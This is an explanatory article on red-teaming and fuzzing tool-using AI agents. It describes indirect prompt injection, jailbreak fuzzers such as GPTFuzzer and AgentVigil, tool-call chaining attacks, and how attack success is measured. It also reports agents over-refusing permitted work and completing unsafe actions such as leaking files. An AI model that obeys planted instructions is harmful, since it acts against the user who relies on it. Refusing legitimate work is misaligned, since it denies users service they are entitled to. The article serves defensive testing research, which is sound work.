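# Fuzzing and red-teaming of tool-using multimodal AI agents for unsafe actions

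## Agents, unsafe actions and fuzzing

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a mail program or a calendar, and reading what the tools return. A multimodal agent also takes in images or sound. Because an agent can act, it can directly cause harm that a chatbot cannot, such as sending a private file to a stranger, deleting records or paying the wrong person. An unsafe action is a tool call, or a series of them, that causes harm or breaks a stated rule, even if the agent's written reply is a refusal.

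Red-teaming means attacking a system before real attackers do, to find the inputs that cause unsafe actions. Fuzzing is automated testing that varies inputs, runs the system on them and keeps the variants worth pursuing. Programmers have fuzzed ordinary software since the late 1980s. Researchers applied the idea to chat models around 2023 and later to agents, where they look for tool calls that should not have happened.

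### The agent loop

In a made-up, harmless example, a user photographs a paper invitation to a picnic and sends the picture to an agent that has a weather tool and a calendar tool. She asks it to look up the weather in the city on the invitation and add it to the picnic's entry in her calendar. The model processes the request and the picture, and writes that the city is New York and the next step is to get the weather there. It then produces a tool call, a structured request that names the weather tool and gives "New York" as the location. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result (72°F, partly cloudy) to the model's input. The model then calls the calendar tool, receives a confirmation and writes a reply to the user.

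A tool-call trace is the ordered record of the tools an agent called and the arguments it gave them. A trajectory also includes the agent's reasoning and the results the tools returned. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue that testing should be based on trajectories because many failures appear only there. They note that agents that fix reported problems in software projects often need more than 40 steps.

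*T-MAP* (2026), a paper on automated search for attacks on agents, gives the loop a compact notation. For a prompt x and at most K steps, the trajectory is

h(x) = {(r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (r_K, a_K, o_K)},

where r is a piece of reasoning, a an action and o the observation that comes back. At step k the model draws r_k at random from a probability distribution that depends on the whole history so far. It then draws a_k from a distribution that depends on that history and on r_k, and the environment supplies o_k. Much of the trouble in testing agents is already visible in this. Chance enters twice at every step. Each observation also joins the history on which all later draws depend, so a sentence on a web page, or on a picnic invitation, can influence the next tool call by the same route as the user's own words.

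### Tool schemas and the Model Context Protocol

To call a tool, the model needs a schema describing it, and works from that schema rather than from the tool's code. The weather tool above comes from the documentation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). In the specification's section on tools (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the weather tool's schema has a name, a one-line description and a list of inputs. The one required input is a location, a text field for a city name or zip code.

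*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a survey of attacks on agents (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), dates structured tool calls of this kind to 2023. At that time, developers had to write separate adapter code for every service. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user's application contains a client that connects to a server, which offers tools. The client gets the list of tools from the server, passes their schemas to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. MCP's July 2026 release announcement reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

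The specification leaves the choice of tool to the model. It recommends, but does not require, that a person can always refuse a call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The July 2026 version has no sessions, so a server that must keep track of something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model has to copy into its later calls. An agent's options at step five may therefore depend on a string it received at step two.

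The user supplied the photograph of the invitation, but tools can also return images and sound. An MCP result may contain text, an image or an audio clip, with images and audio sent as encoded data labelled with the file format. An agent that operates a computer through its screen typically gets a new screenshot after each click. In a typical multimodal model, an encoder divides an image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, in the same form as the lists that represent pieces of text. The model then processes patches and text together. Audio is converted in a similar way, in short slices, unless the system first transcribes the speech and gives the model only the text. Either way, printed or spoken words enter the same history as the user's request, and the format does not reliably distinguish words that merely appear in an image or recording from actual instructions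 to the agent.

### Attackers and levels of access

The attacker may be the user, who attempts a jailbreak by writing a prompt that asks for something harmful and is worded to get past the system's safeguards. *T-MAP* deals with attacks of this kind.

The attacker may also be a third party who never talks to the agent but plants instructions in content that it will process for someone else. Suppose the host of the picnic had added a line in small type at the foot of the invitation, telling AI assistants to also write "bring lemonade" in the calendar. If the agent does so, the host has carried out a harmless indirect prompt injection. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot access the agent but controls something it will read, such as a website, an online document or a tool server. In one hypothetical example, a programmer connects a coding agent to a security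 scanner without knowing that an attacker runs it. The scanner returns ordinary reports until the programmer trusts it, then returns instructions to leak a secret file.

Jailbreaks and injections may lead to the same tool calls, but the agent should respond to them differently. It should refuse a jailbreak. When it meets an injection, it should ignore the planted text and finish the honest user's legitimate task. An agent that gave up at every suspicious sentence would resist injections but be of little use to the user. Zhang and colleagues count wasting the agent's time among an attacker's possible goals. Other attacks fit neither category neatly. Ferrag and colleagues catalogue over thirty techniques, including backdoors in a model's weights and flaws in the protocols that connect agents.

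Testers differ in how much they can see. In black-box testing, they see only the reply or whether the attack worked. In grey-box testing, they also see some record of the run, which for an agent is usually the tool-call trace. In white-box testing, they can see the model's internals, such as its weights and the numbers that pass between its layers. The terms come from software testing. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the categories as blurred even there, because black-box tools may collect some information about their runs and white-box tools often use approximations.

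A tester also has more access than an attacker. Zhang and colleagues have in mind developers checking their own product, who can run the user's task as often as they like and simulate whatever the hostile tool returns. An outsider with one poisoned web page can do neither. An injection found through such testing is a real weakness, but how easily testers find it in the laboratory is little evidence of how easily an outsider would have found it.

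### Fuzzing, from UNIX to OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing grew out of an accident described by Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them was working from home over a dial-up connection on a stormy night, and the rain put stray characters into his commands. They expected the noise but were surprised that it crashed basic programs. They then wrote a program called *fuzz* to generate streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. A utility failed if it crashed or hung, and passed otherwise, however odd its output. On each version that they tested fully, roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities failed. According to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, Miller had set the exercise for a graduate class in autumn 1988, and the study was published in 1990.

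The vocabulary settled later. Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" from the space of inputs the program expects. A seed is an input, usually a well-formed one, from which the fuzzer makes variants, and each change to a seed is a mutation. The oracle is the check that decides whether a given run broke the rule under test. Their general algorithm is a loop:

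1. Choose a seed and the settings to use with it.
2. Generate test inputs from the seed.
3. Run the program on them and apply the oracle.
4. Update the collection of seeds in the light of what the runs revealed.
5. Stop, or go back to the first step.

In Miller's *fuzz*, the results of one run did not affect the next. Zalewski points out in *american fuzzy lop* that this kind of blind mutation is unlikely ever to reach some parts of a program. His fuzzer, usually known as AFL, uses branch coverage as feedback. A branch is a point where a program can continue in more than one way, and branch coverage records which ways the tests have taken. AFL records each pair of code blocks that run consecutively. Runs through A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five blocks but produce different pairs, so AFL distinguishes them. When a mutated file produces a new pair, AFL adds the file to its queue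 to mutate later.

The feedback makes a large difference. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old document by its own description, compares AFL with blind fuzzing on a program that applies patches to text files. The only seed was a dummy file that exercised 163 branches. Blind fuzzing reached 265 branches, while AFL reached 2,597 over a comparable number of cycles. The best input from blind fuzzing matched the first four bytes of a valid patch file, whereas AFL assembled a patch with four separate chunks. AFL also keeps the useful inputs it found earlier alongside new ones. Earlier fuzzers that carried forward a single best input did not do substantially better than blind fuzzing in these tests.

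Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* reports that by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, put its false-alarm rate near zero and contrast it with AI agents that scan code, whose reports are often wrong. A crash is strong evidence of a bug. Fuzzers can also detect faults that don't normally cause a crash, if someone can write a check for them. Zalewski suggests, for instance, making a program abort whenever two libraries give different answers to the same calculation. Fuzzing an agent requires this kind of check because an agent that leaks a file keeps running as normal.

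In the picnic example, a tester might use this loop to find out whether some harmless rewording of the request makes the agent delete the calendar entry instead of adding a note. The original request is the seed and each rewording is a mutation. The tester runs the agent on a dummy calendar, and the oracle checks the calendar afterwards. The fuzzer's feedback can be the outcome alone or the list of tools the agent called. AFL's branch coverage helps little here because the code around the model takes much the same branches whichever tool the model picks.

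Red-teaming is broader than fuzzing. For language models, it began with people writing prompts by hand, which human testers still do. *T-MAP* traces the move to automated methods: attacker models that learn to write hostile prompts, white-box methods that use a model's gradients (a measure of how its output shifts as the input changes), and black-box methods that refine a prompt over repeated attempts. Fuzzing is one of these automated methods, although fuzzers also look for plain defects that involve no attacker, such as a tool that breaks on an ordinary request. Human testers can invent a type of attack that no mutation rule would produce, but automation can run many more tests. There is room for more, since Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of the tests concerned security, performance, privacy or similar qualities.

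### Why agents are harder to test than programs

After AFL flips a bit in an image file, an image library may still try to open it. An agent takes its input in ordinary language, and random changes to the characters of a request mostly produce gibberish, which the model ignores or rejects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mutations for agents have to preserve grammar and meaning, and that a well-trained model can easily spot planted instructions unrelated to the user's task. Language also complicates the oracle. A tester cannot compare the output with one expected answer, because several differently worded replies to the picnic request would all be correct.

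An agent can also behave differently from one run to the next on the same input. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent through 32 test points five times. Fifteen points passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests tool-calling agents on visual tasks, found similarly steady success rates over three full repeats, with standard deviations of 1.21% for one model and 0.70% for another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), however, found that single-run scores spanned ranges of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 trajectories from six agent systems. The spread persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from word choice.

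These results conflict less than they seem to, because variation on individual tasks largely cancels out in a total. A fuzzer doesn't benefit from this cancelling, because it keeps or discards each input based on how the agent responded to it. It may therefore keep an input that succeeded once by luck, or discard one that works half the time.

Variation between runs also grows along the trajectory. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of professional tasks in real business software, reports a case in which three runs of the same model on the same task ended very differently, and one scored zero. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this to small decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step, because each early difference leads to others. Variation was greatest on tasks that spanned several applications.

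Harm can emerge just as slowly. Huo and colleagues describe agents that misread an instruction in the first step and show no sign of it until much later, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the failure. If the model misreads the date on the picnic invitation, every call it makes may still be valid, and the mistake surfaces only when the user finds the note on the wrong day. When an attacker is involved, each step may look normal on its own. Many agents routinely read private files and send messages, so the unsafe action may be sending a message that contains the contents of a private file.

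## How a test decides that an unsafe action took place

Every attack success rate depends on an oracle, the check that decides whether an unsafe action took place. An agent seldom crashes when it does harm, so the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and where to look for evidence of it. Most tests check the state of the environment after the run, apply rules to the tool calls, or have another language model judge the trajectory.

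### Checks on the environment

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents against indirect prompt injection in four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent uses tools to read and change dummy data in each environment. A user task is an honest request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris. Placeholders in the data, for instance in the body of an email, mark where the attacker's text goes. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task from the same environment, so 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks yield 629 test cases.

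Each task has a hand-written check, a short function that returns true or false. In the picnic example, the check for the user task would look for the weather in the calendar entry, and the check for the injection task would look for "bring lemonade". If "bring lemonade" is there, the attack succeeded, even if the agent told the user that it had ignored a suspicious line.

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite an injection. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, notes that the same run can count toward both of the last two rates. The paper uses a later version of AgentDojo with 949 test cases.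 All the added cases are in the workspace suite, which grew from 240 to 560 cases and therefore has more weight in an overall average.

Hand-written checks can mislead when the tasks they score are flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the attacker's text replaced the contents of a bill that the user wanted to pay. No agent could have completed that task, so the measured utility under attack fell regardless of how the agent behaved. *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of AgentDojo listed in the US government's data catalogue, fixes some bugs in the tasks and removes some low-quality tasks.

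A check of the final state can also miss harm that occurs outside the environment. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that installs a package that secretly sends passwords to an outsider. The trajectory may show only an ordinary installation command and a success message, while the receiving server's log shows that the passwords arrived. The 212 test tasks therefore come with checks that read server logs, run the code the agent produced, and inspect files and databases.

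An agent may pass a safety test only because it was unable to carry out the unsafe action. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection worked. Feng and colleagues control for this by pairing each risky task with a harmless version that requires the same work, and they score safety only where the agent completes the harmless version. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless versions and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks.

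### Rules on calls and arguments

A rule about tool calls can be checked from the tool-call trace alone. For example, an attack might count as successful if the agent called the mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient. Tests often combine such rules with state checks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models on AgentDojo, determined success from both the resulting state and the trace.

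The result depends on how closely the agent's arguments must match the attacker's goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which studies a defence against injection, counts an attack on AgentDojo as a strict success when the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required arguments. Its relaxed measure also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments, such as a calendar entry with the wrong text. Including these attempts brings the relaxed rate closer to how often the agent fell for the injection, while the strict rate is closer to the damage done.

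*Render Before Reading* also shows that a zero attack success rate can mislead. Under the default system prompt, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded in the reported trials. In the traces, the agent often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The experiments therefore used a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification.

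Fixed rules work badly where permission changes during the conversation. A manager's approval may expire, or the recipient of a report may change from a colleague to an outsider, so the same call is allowed at one point and forbidden later. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) judge each action against the policy in force when the agent takes it. If what the agent did conflicts with what it wrote, they go by what it did. They sort runs into five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal (declining something permitted) and indeterminate (a broken tool cut the run short). Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unsafe completion rate of 41% and an over-refusal rate of 30%. An attack success rate alone would not have shown its tendency to refuse legitimate work.

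### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that scores prompts, replies or trajectories. It can assess goals that nobody has written a check for, which matters when a search generates hundreds of new attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using one because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judge that reads it.

Judges also make ordinary mistakes. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a judge model with hard-coded state checks on 120 tasks in desktop software. The checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. That comparison was about whether agents had finished their tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) made a similar comparison for attacks. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, read the agent's first response and scored how far the agent seemed to intend to follow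 the injection. AgentDojo's checks then determined whether the attack had succeeded. The judge missed no successful attack, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported were real when the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and only 29.4% when it was GPT-5.

Even so, the judge's overall accuracy on GPT-5 was 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it correctly recognised most failures. Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to steer their search and took their published rates from AgentDojo's checks, so the judge's errors could waste effort but did not inflate the results.

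Where a judge does supply the published rate, its errors shift that rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true probability of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second.

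False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If an attack works 5% of the time, a judge that catches every success but also flags 10% of the failed attempts will report a 14.5% success rate.

Using several judges helps only if they agree more often than they would by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), which confirms failures with a panel of three judges, reports that judges can have high raw agreement but almost none beyond chance. For example, two judges that each answered "failure" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of cases. A judge's accuracy on familiar material also does not carry over to new attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of text replies and found that they performed near chance when the attacks or the target models changed.

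### From refusal to realised harm

A yes-or-no verdict also hides how far an attack got. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, and the check recorded a failed attack each time. *T-MAP* has its judge place each trajectory at one of four levels instead:

- **Refused:** the agent makes no tool call, whether it declines or simply gives no answer.
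- **Error:** it makes a call that fails, for example because of a bad argument or a missing permission.
- **Weak success:** its calls run, but a critical step is missing.
- **Realised:** it completes all the critical steps through tool calls.

*T-MAP* compares its search with a simpler one that rewrites earlier prompts without analysing trajectories. Across five sets of tools, the agent refused 23.1% of the simpler search's final prompts on average and fully realised the harm for 32.5%. The other 44.4% ended in errors or partial success. This share was largest when the agent used Gmail, where it refused 20.3% of the prompts and fully realised the harm for 10.9%. With *T-MAP*'s own prompts, the agent refused 12.5% on average and fully realised the harm for 57.8%. Counting every prompt that wasn't refused as a success would put the two methods 10.6 percentage points apart, but they differ by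 25.3 points in fully realised harm.

The middle levels still indicate a problem for the developer. If a missing permission stopped the call, the agent had already tried to make it, and the same attempt might succeed on a system with looser permissions.

*T-MAP*'s rates also describe selected prompts. Each search tried 300 prompts per set of tools, and the rates are for the 64 it kept, which were the best for each combination of risk and attack style. The judge was somewhat strict. In a check on 96 trajectories, it gave "weak success" to 29.8% of those that people had labelled "realised".

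### Harmless calls that add up to harm

Suppose the picnic has a budget of $50 and the agent may place orders of up to $20 without asking. Three $20 orders are each within the order limit, but together they exceed the budget. A rule applied to one call at a time will pass all three. To catch the problem, the oracle has to add up the orders or check the account afterwards.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, studies attacks that exploit this gap. The attacker is the user. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last reveals the harm. A second model runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-looking user messages that would lead to the early calls. The agent under test receives this conversation as its history. A fourth model then tries to obtain the last call by sending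 the agent up to three new messages, adapting each to the agent's response. GPT-4.1 judges whether the agent reached the attacker's goal.

Li and colleagues ran the method's 483 cases on eight models. On average, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases after the first live message and 91.2% after the third. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 87.4% to 93.4%. Magistral-Small had the lowest final rate, 77.8%, because it sometimes could not finish the task, though it rarely refused.

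These rates probably overstate the danger of a complete chain, because the agent never had the chance to refuse the early steps. Chaining also explains only part of the success. On 390 of the cases, a single message with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for STAC, which suggests that chaining makes an already vulnerable agent more vulnerable.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence prompt that tells the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the prompt cut the attack success rate after the first live message from 87.4% to 58.6%. The rate then rose to 80.5% after the second message and 86.7% after the third, 6.7 points below the undefended agent. Over the same three messages, the refusal rate fell from 29.8% to 5.8%. Testing with only one message would therefore overstate how well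 the prompt protects against a persistent attacker.

### Attempts, tasks and repeated tries

Even with a perfect oracle, the same runs can yield very different success rates, depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose a tester has ten picnic invitations, each asking AI assistants to add "bring lemonade" to the calendar, and runs the agent ten times on each. The agent adds the words nine times for one invitation, three times for another, once each for four more, and never for the remaining four. That is 16 successes in 100 runs, but six of the ten invitations succeeded at least once.

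| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt that succeeds | 16 of 100 attempts | 16% |
| A task on which most attempts succeed | 1 of 10 tasks | 10% |
| A task on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds | 6 of 10 tasks | 60% |

The success rate per attempt estimates how often an attack works when the attacker gets one try at a randomly chosen task. Counting the tasks with at least one success suits an attacker who can keep trying, but this count rises with the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 10%, that is 65% after ten tries and over 99% after fifty.

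Hofer and colleagues report both kinds of rate for GPT-5 on 80 pairs of user and injection tasks. Injections written to work across many tasks succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and injections tailored to a single task in 4.5%. Over four separate attempts, the general injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs and the tailored ones on about 14%, so the tailored injections worked on fewer pairs but more reliably. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang and colleagues measure, for each user task, the share of injection tasks that the agent completes at least once within a limit of 100 runs.

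A jailbreak can look much better than another simply because it was allowed more responses per request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of text jailbreaks in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the older one had a single response. They also sampled 50 responses from one chat model to each of 160 requests, without using a jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. This is close to the 88% an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak on that model, though the two studies used different judges.

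Results from a single search can also be misleading. In *T-MAP*'s main results for an agent with file tools, the simpler search reached 71.9% realised harm, but it averaged 51.0% over three searches with different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. *T-MAP*'s own search varied much less, averaging 85.9% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Repeating the search shows how much its results depend on chance, and rerunning a finished attack shows how reliably that attack works. Hofer and colleagues did both, running four searches for each task pair and testing every resulting injection six times.

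## Search that sees only success or failure

A black-box tester often learns only whether an attack on an agent worked. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer for indirect prompt injection that uses only this signal. The attacker can use the agent as any customer can, test injections on tasks like those of real users, and check the result afterwards, for instance by looking for a private file in the inbox meant to receive it. The attacker cannot see the tool calls or the model's reasoning.

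### Why a yes-or-no signal is sparse

Suppose a tester tries ten wordings of the "bring lemonade" line on the picnic invitation, and all ten fail. The agent ignores the line in nine cases, but with the tenth wording it opens the calendar entry, drafts the words and then stops to ask the user. A tester watching the run would keep refining the tenth wording, but a fuzzer that records only success or failure would score all ten the same. In ordinary software, AFL rewards this kind of partial progress by tracking branch coverage.

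A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only when both answers are equally likely. If an injection works 2% of the time, each run yields about 0.14 bits on average, and the tester needs an average of 50 runs to see one success. Until then, the fuzzer has no basis for ranking one seed above another. Wang and colleagues warn that fuzzing on such a signal can become random search.

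One remedy is a graded score that gives credit for partial progress. Hofer and colleagues, for example, used a judge model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But such a judge needs access to the agent's response and tool calls. AgentVigil uses only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. To get more information from these outcomes, it runs every seed on many tasks and measures the fraction that succeed, and it starts from prompts that already succeed some of the time.

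### GPTFuzzer, the ancestor

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaking chat models. Its initial seeds are 77 human-written templates, each with a gap for a forbidden question. In each round, the fuzzer picks a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it, fills the gap and sends the result to the target model. A small classifier, which matched human labels on 96% of the replies in a validation set, then labels whether the reply complied. The new template joins the pool if it gets a compliant reply to at least one question.

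Llama-2-7B-Chat was the most resistant to handwritten templates of the three models Yu and colleagues tested. The best handwritten template worked on 20% of 100 questions, and the best template the fuzzer produced in 50,000 queries worked on 60%. When the query budget was small, the results depended heavily on the starting templates. For 46 of the questions, no handwritten template had worked. The fuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates, using about 22 queries per question. When it started from templates that had never worked on this model, it succeeded on 21 and used an average of 359 queries per question.

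AgentVigil applies GPTFuzzer's loop to attacks planted in the web pages or emails that an agent reads. GPTFuzzer's attacker writes the whole input and gets an immediate reply, whereas here the attacker controls only a fragment of what the agent reads, and the agent may take several steps before reading it. Success now means an action in the environment, so AgentVigil uses the benchmark's own checks instead of the classifier. Each trial also takes more computation, because one run of an agent involves many calls to the model. GPTFuzzer used 50,000 queries to produce about 500 new templates, while AgentVigil made 30 new seeds in its main experiment on AgentDojo.

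### Starting corpus and mutations

Wang and colleagues collected their starting templates from people's own ideas, websites and earlier research on injection. Each template has placeholders for details such as the user's task and the attacker's goal, so it can be used in any test case. The fuzzer first runs every template to see which ones work.

In each round it then picks one of five mutations at random and has a helper model, GPT-4o-mini, carry it out. They are essentially the same five that GPTFuzzer used. Applied to the lemonade line, they would do the following:

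- **Shorten:** cut the line to a few words.
- **Expand:** add context, such as a remark that the day will be hot.
- **Rephrase:** keep the meaning and change the wording.
- **Crossover:** merge the line with a second seed.
- **Generate similar:** write a new line in the same style with different content.

All five mutations are general-purpose edits that don't depend on why a seed failed, which the fuzzer cannot determine. They seem to work best in combination. When Yu and colleagues restricted GPTFuzzer to a single type of mutation, the best template's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 60% to between 23% (shortening only) and 47% (crossover only). Wang and colleagues did not run a similar test for agents.

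### A score with a bonus for new ground

Each new seed runs on a random sample of test cases. If it succeeds on s of n cases, and m of those are cases that no earlier seed had broken, then

score = s/n + C × m/n,

where C sets the weight of the bonus. Take C = 1 and two seeds that each run on 20 cases. The first succeeds on seven, all of which had fallen before, and scores 0.35. The second succeeds on only five, but three of them are new, so it scores 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 and ranks higher. Without the bonus, the search would tend to polish whatever already works on the easy cases.

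The bonus makes a seed's score depend on when it is tried. The second seed would have scored lower if another seed had reached those three cases first, and seeds from the opening rounds have an advantage because almost every case they reach is new.

A search can also break more tasks without finding more weaknesses. If a single trick works in 50 test cases, the search receives the bonus 50 times. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison from the red-teaming study ASPIRE. A search that only refined what already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% but found 81. ASPIRE counts combinations of consequence, method and environment, so a new method can count as a separate vulnerability even when the harm is the same.

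### Choosing the next seed

The fuzzer must now choose which seed to mutate. If it always picks the highest scorer, it may use all its runs on the descendants of one lucky seed, but picking at random wastes runs on seeds that rarely work.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, studied this dilemma in the form of a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each machine pays out at an unknown average rate. The gambler wants to play the best one but can find it only by spending money on the others. Their rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), plays every machine once and from then on plays the machine j with the highest value of

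x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is machine j's average payout so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, nⱼ is the number of times the gambler has played it, and n is the total number of plays on all machines. The square root is a margin of error that shrinks as the gambler plays the machine more, so the rule scores each machine at roughly the highest average payout that is still plausible given the results so far.

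Now let the machines be two seeds, after 100 tries in all. Seed A has succeeded in 60% of 90 tries and seed B in 30% of 10 tries. Since ln 100 is about 4.61, the sums are:

- **Seed A:** 0.60 + √(9.21/90) = 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92
- **Seed B:** 0.30 + √(9.21/10) = 0.30 + 0.96 = 1.26

The rule picks B, although A has done twice as well, because ten tries are too few to judge B reliably. B's margin shrinks with each try, and if its average stays at 30%, the rule returns to A after 15 more.

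Seeds differ from slot machines in that new ones keep appearing, each derived from an older one. Both fuzzers therefore store their seeds in a tree, with each variant attached to the seed it came from. They search the tree with a method adapted from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from board-game programs. GPTFuzzer starts at the root and moves at each level to the child with the highest UCB value, usually until it reaches a seed without variants. It sometimes stops early so that older seeds get another turn, and it reduces the reward when the path from the root is long. A variant's success also raises the average reward of all its ancestors.

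AgentVigil's simpler version computes a UCB value for every seed in the tree and picks the seed with the highest value, or the top two for a crossover. The first term is the score the seed got when the fuzzer tested it, and later results don't change it. The second term shrinks as the number of variants descended from the seed grows, which steers the search away from families it has already explored.

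How much does the selection rule help? Yu and colleagues tried four rules in GPTFuzzer on Llama-2, and the best template each one produced worked on these shares of the questions:

| Selection rule | Best template | Best five together |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Taking turns | 29% | 59% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| Tree search | 60% | 87% |

Switching from random choice to UCB makes a large difference, but the further difference from switching to tree search is small enough that it could be due to chance, since there is only one figure for each rule.

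UCB1's theoretical guarantee is no help in a search as short as AgentVigil's. Auer and colleagues proved that, over n plays, UCB1 picks a slot machine whose average payout is Δ below the best one's at most about 8 ln n / Δ² times. For a gap of 0.3 and 30 plays, that limit is roughly 300, ten times the total number of plays. Their own experiments ran for 100,000 plays. The proof also assumes that each machine's expected payout stays constant, and a bonus for covering new ground violates that assumption. UCB1 is still a sensible rule for AgentVigil to use, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

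### What AgentVigil found

Wang and colleagues ran the fuzzer on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the agent used OpenAI's o3-mini. The fuzzer used 142 cases for its search, with another 173 set aside for testing, and made three variants in each of ten rounds. On VWA-adv, where agents carry out tasks on websites that contain both text and images, the agent used GPT-4o. The fuzzer used 99 cases for its search, with another 100 set aside for testing, and made ten variants in each of ten rounds.

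| Success rate on the fuzzing cases | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's handcrafted prompts | 38% | 36% |
| Starting corpus | 63% | 54% |
| After fuzzing | 71% | 70% |

The fuzzer's attacks succeeded nearly twice as often as handcrafted ones, but at least half of the gain on each benchmark came from a good starting corpus of known attacks, before the fuzzer had changed a word. On AgentDojo, the corpus contributed 25 of the 33 points gained and fuzzing added the other eight. On VWA-adv, fuzzing added 16 of the 34 points.

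Wang and colleagues also tested the system on AgentDojo with parts removed. When the search started from AgentDojo's handcrafted prompts instead of their corpus, it stopped improving after about four rounds. When it chose seeds at random, it improved much more slowly. The second test removed both the score and the tree-based selection, so it cannot separate the effect of the coverage bonus from that of the UCB rule.

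The prompts carried over well to new tasks for the same model. Wang and colleagues took the five highest-scoring seeds and counted a test case as broken if any of them worked. These prompts broke 65% of the 173 unseen AgentDojo cases, compared with 34% for the handcrafted ones. Some of that lead may come from the extra tries if the handcrafted set had fewer than five prompts. The success rate rose from 22% to 60% in the office workspace, but only from 23% to 38% in the bank.

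On VWA-adv, the five selected prompts succeeded in 60% of the fuzzing cases, ten points less than the search as a whole, and in 59% of the test cases. They were better at misleading the agent about what it saw, such as a product's colour (76% of test cases), than at making it take a different action, such as leaving a comment (42%).

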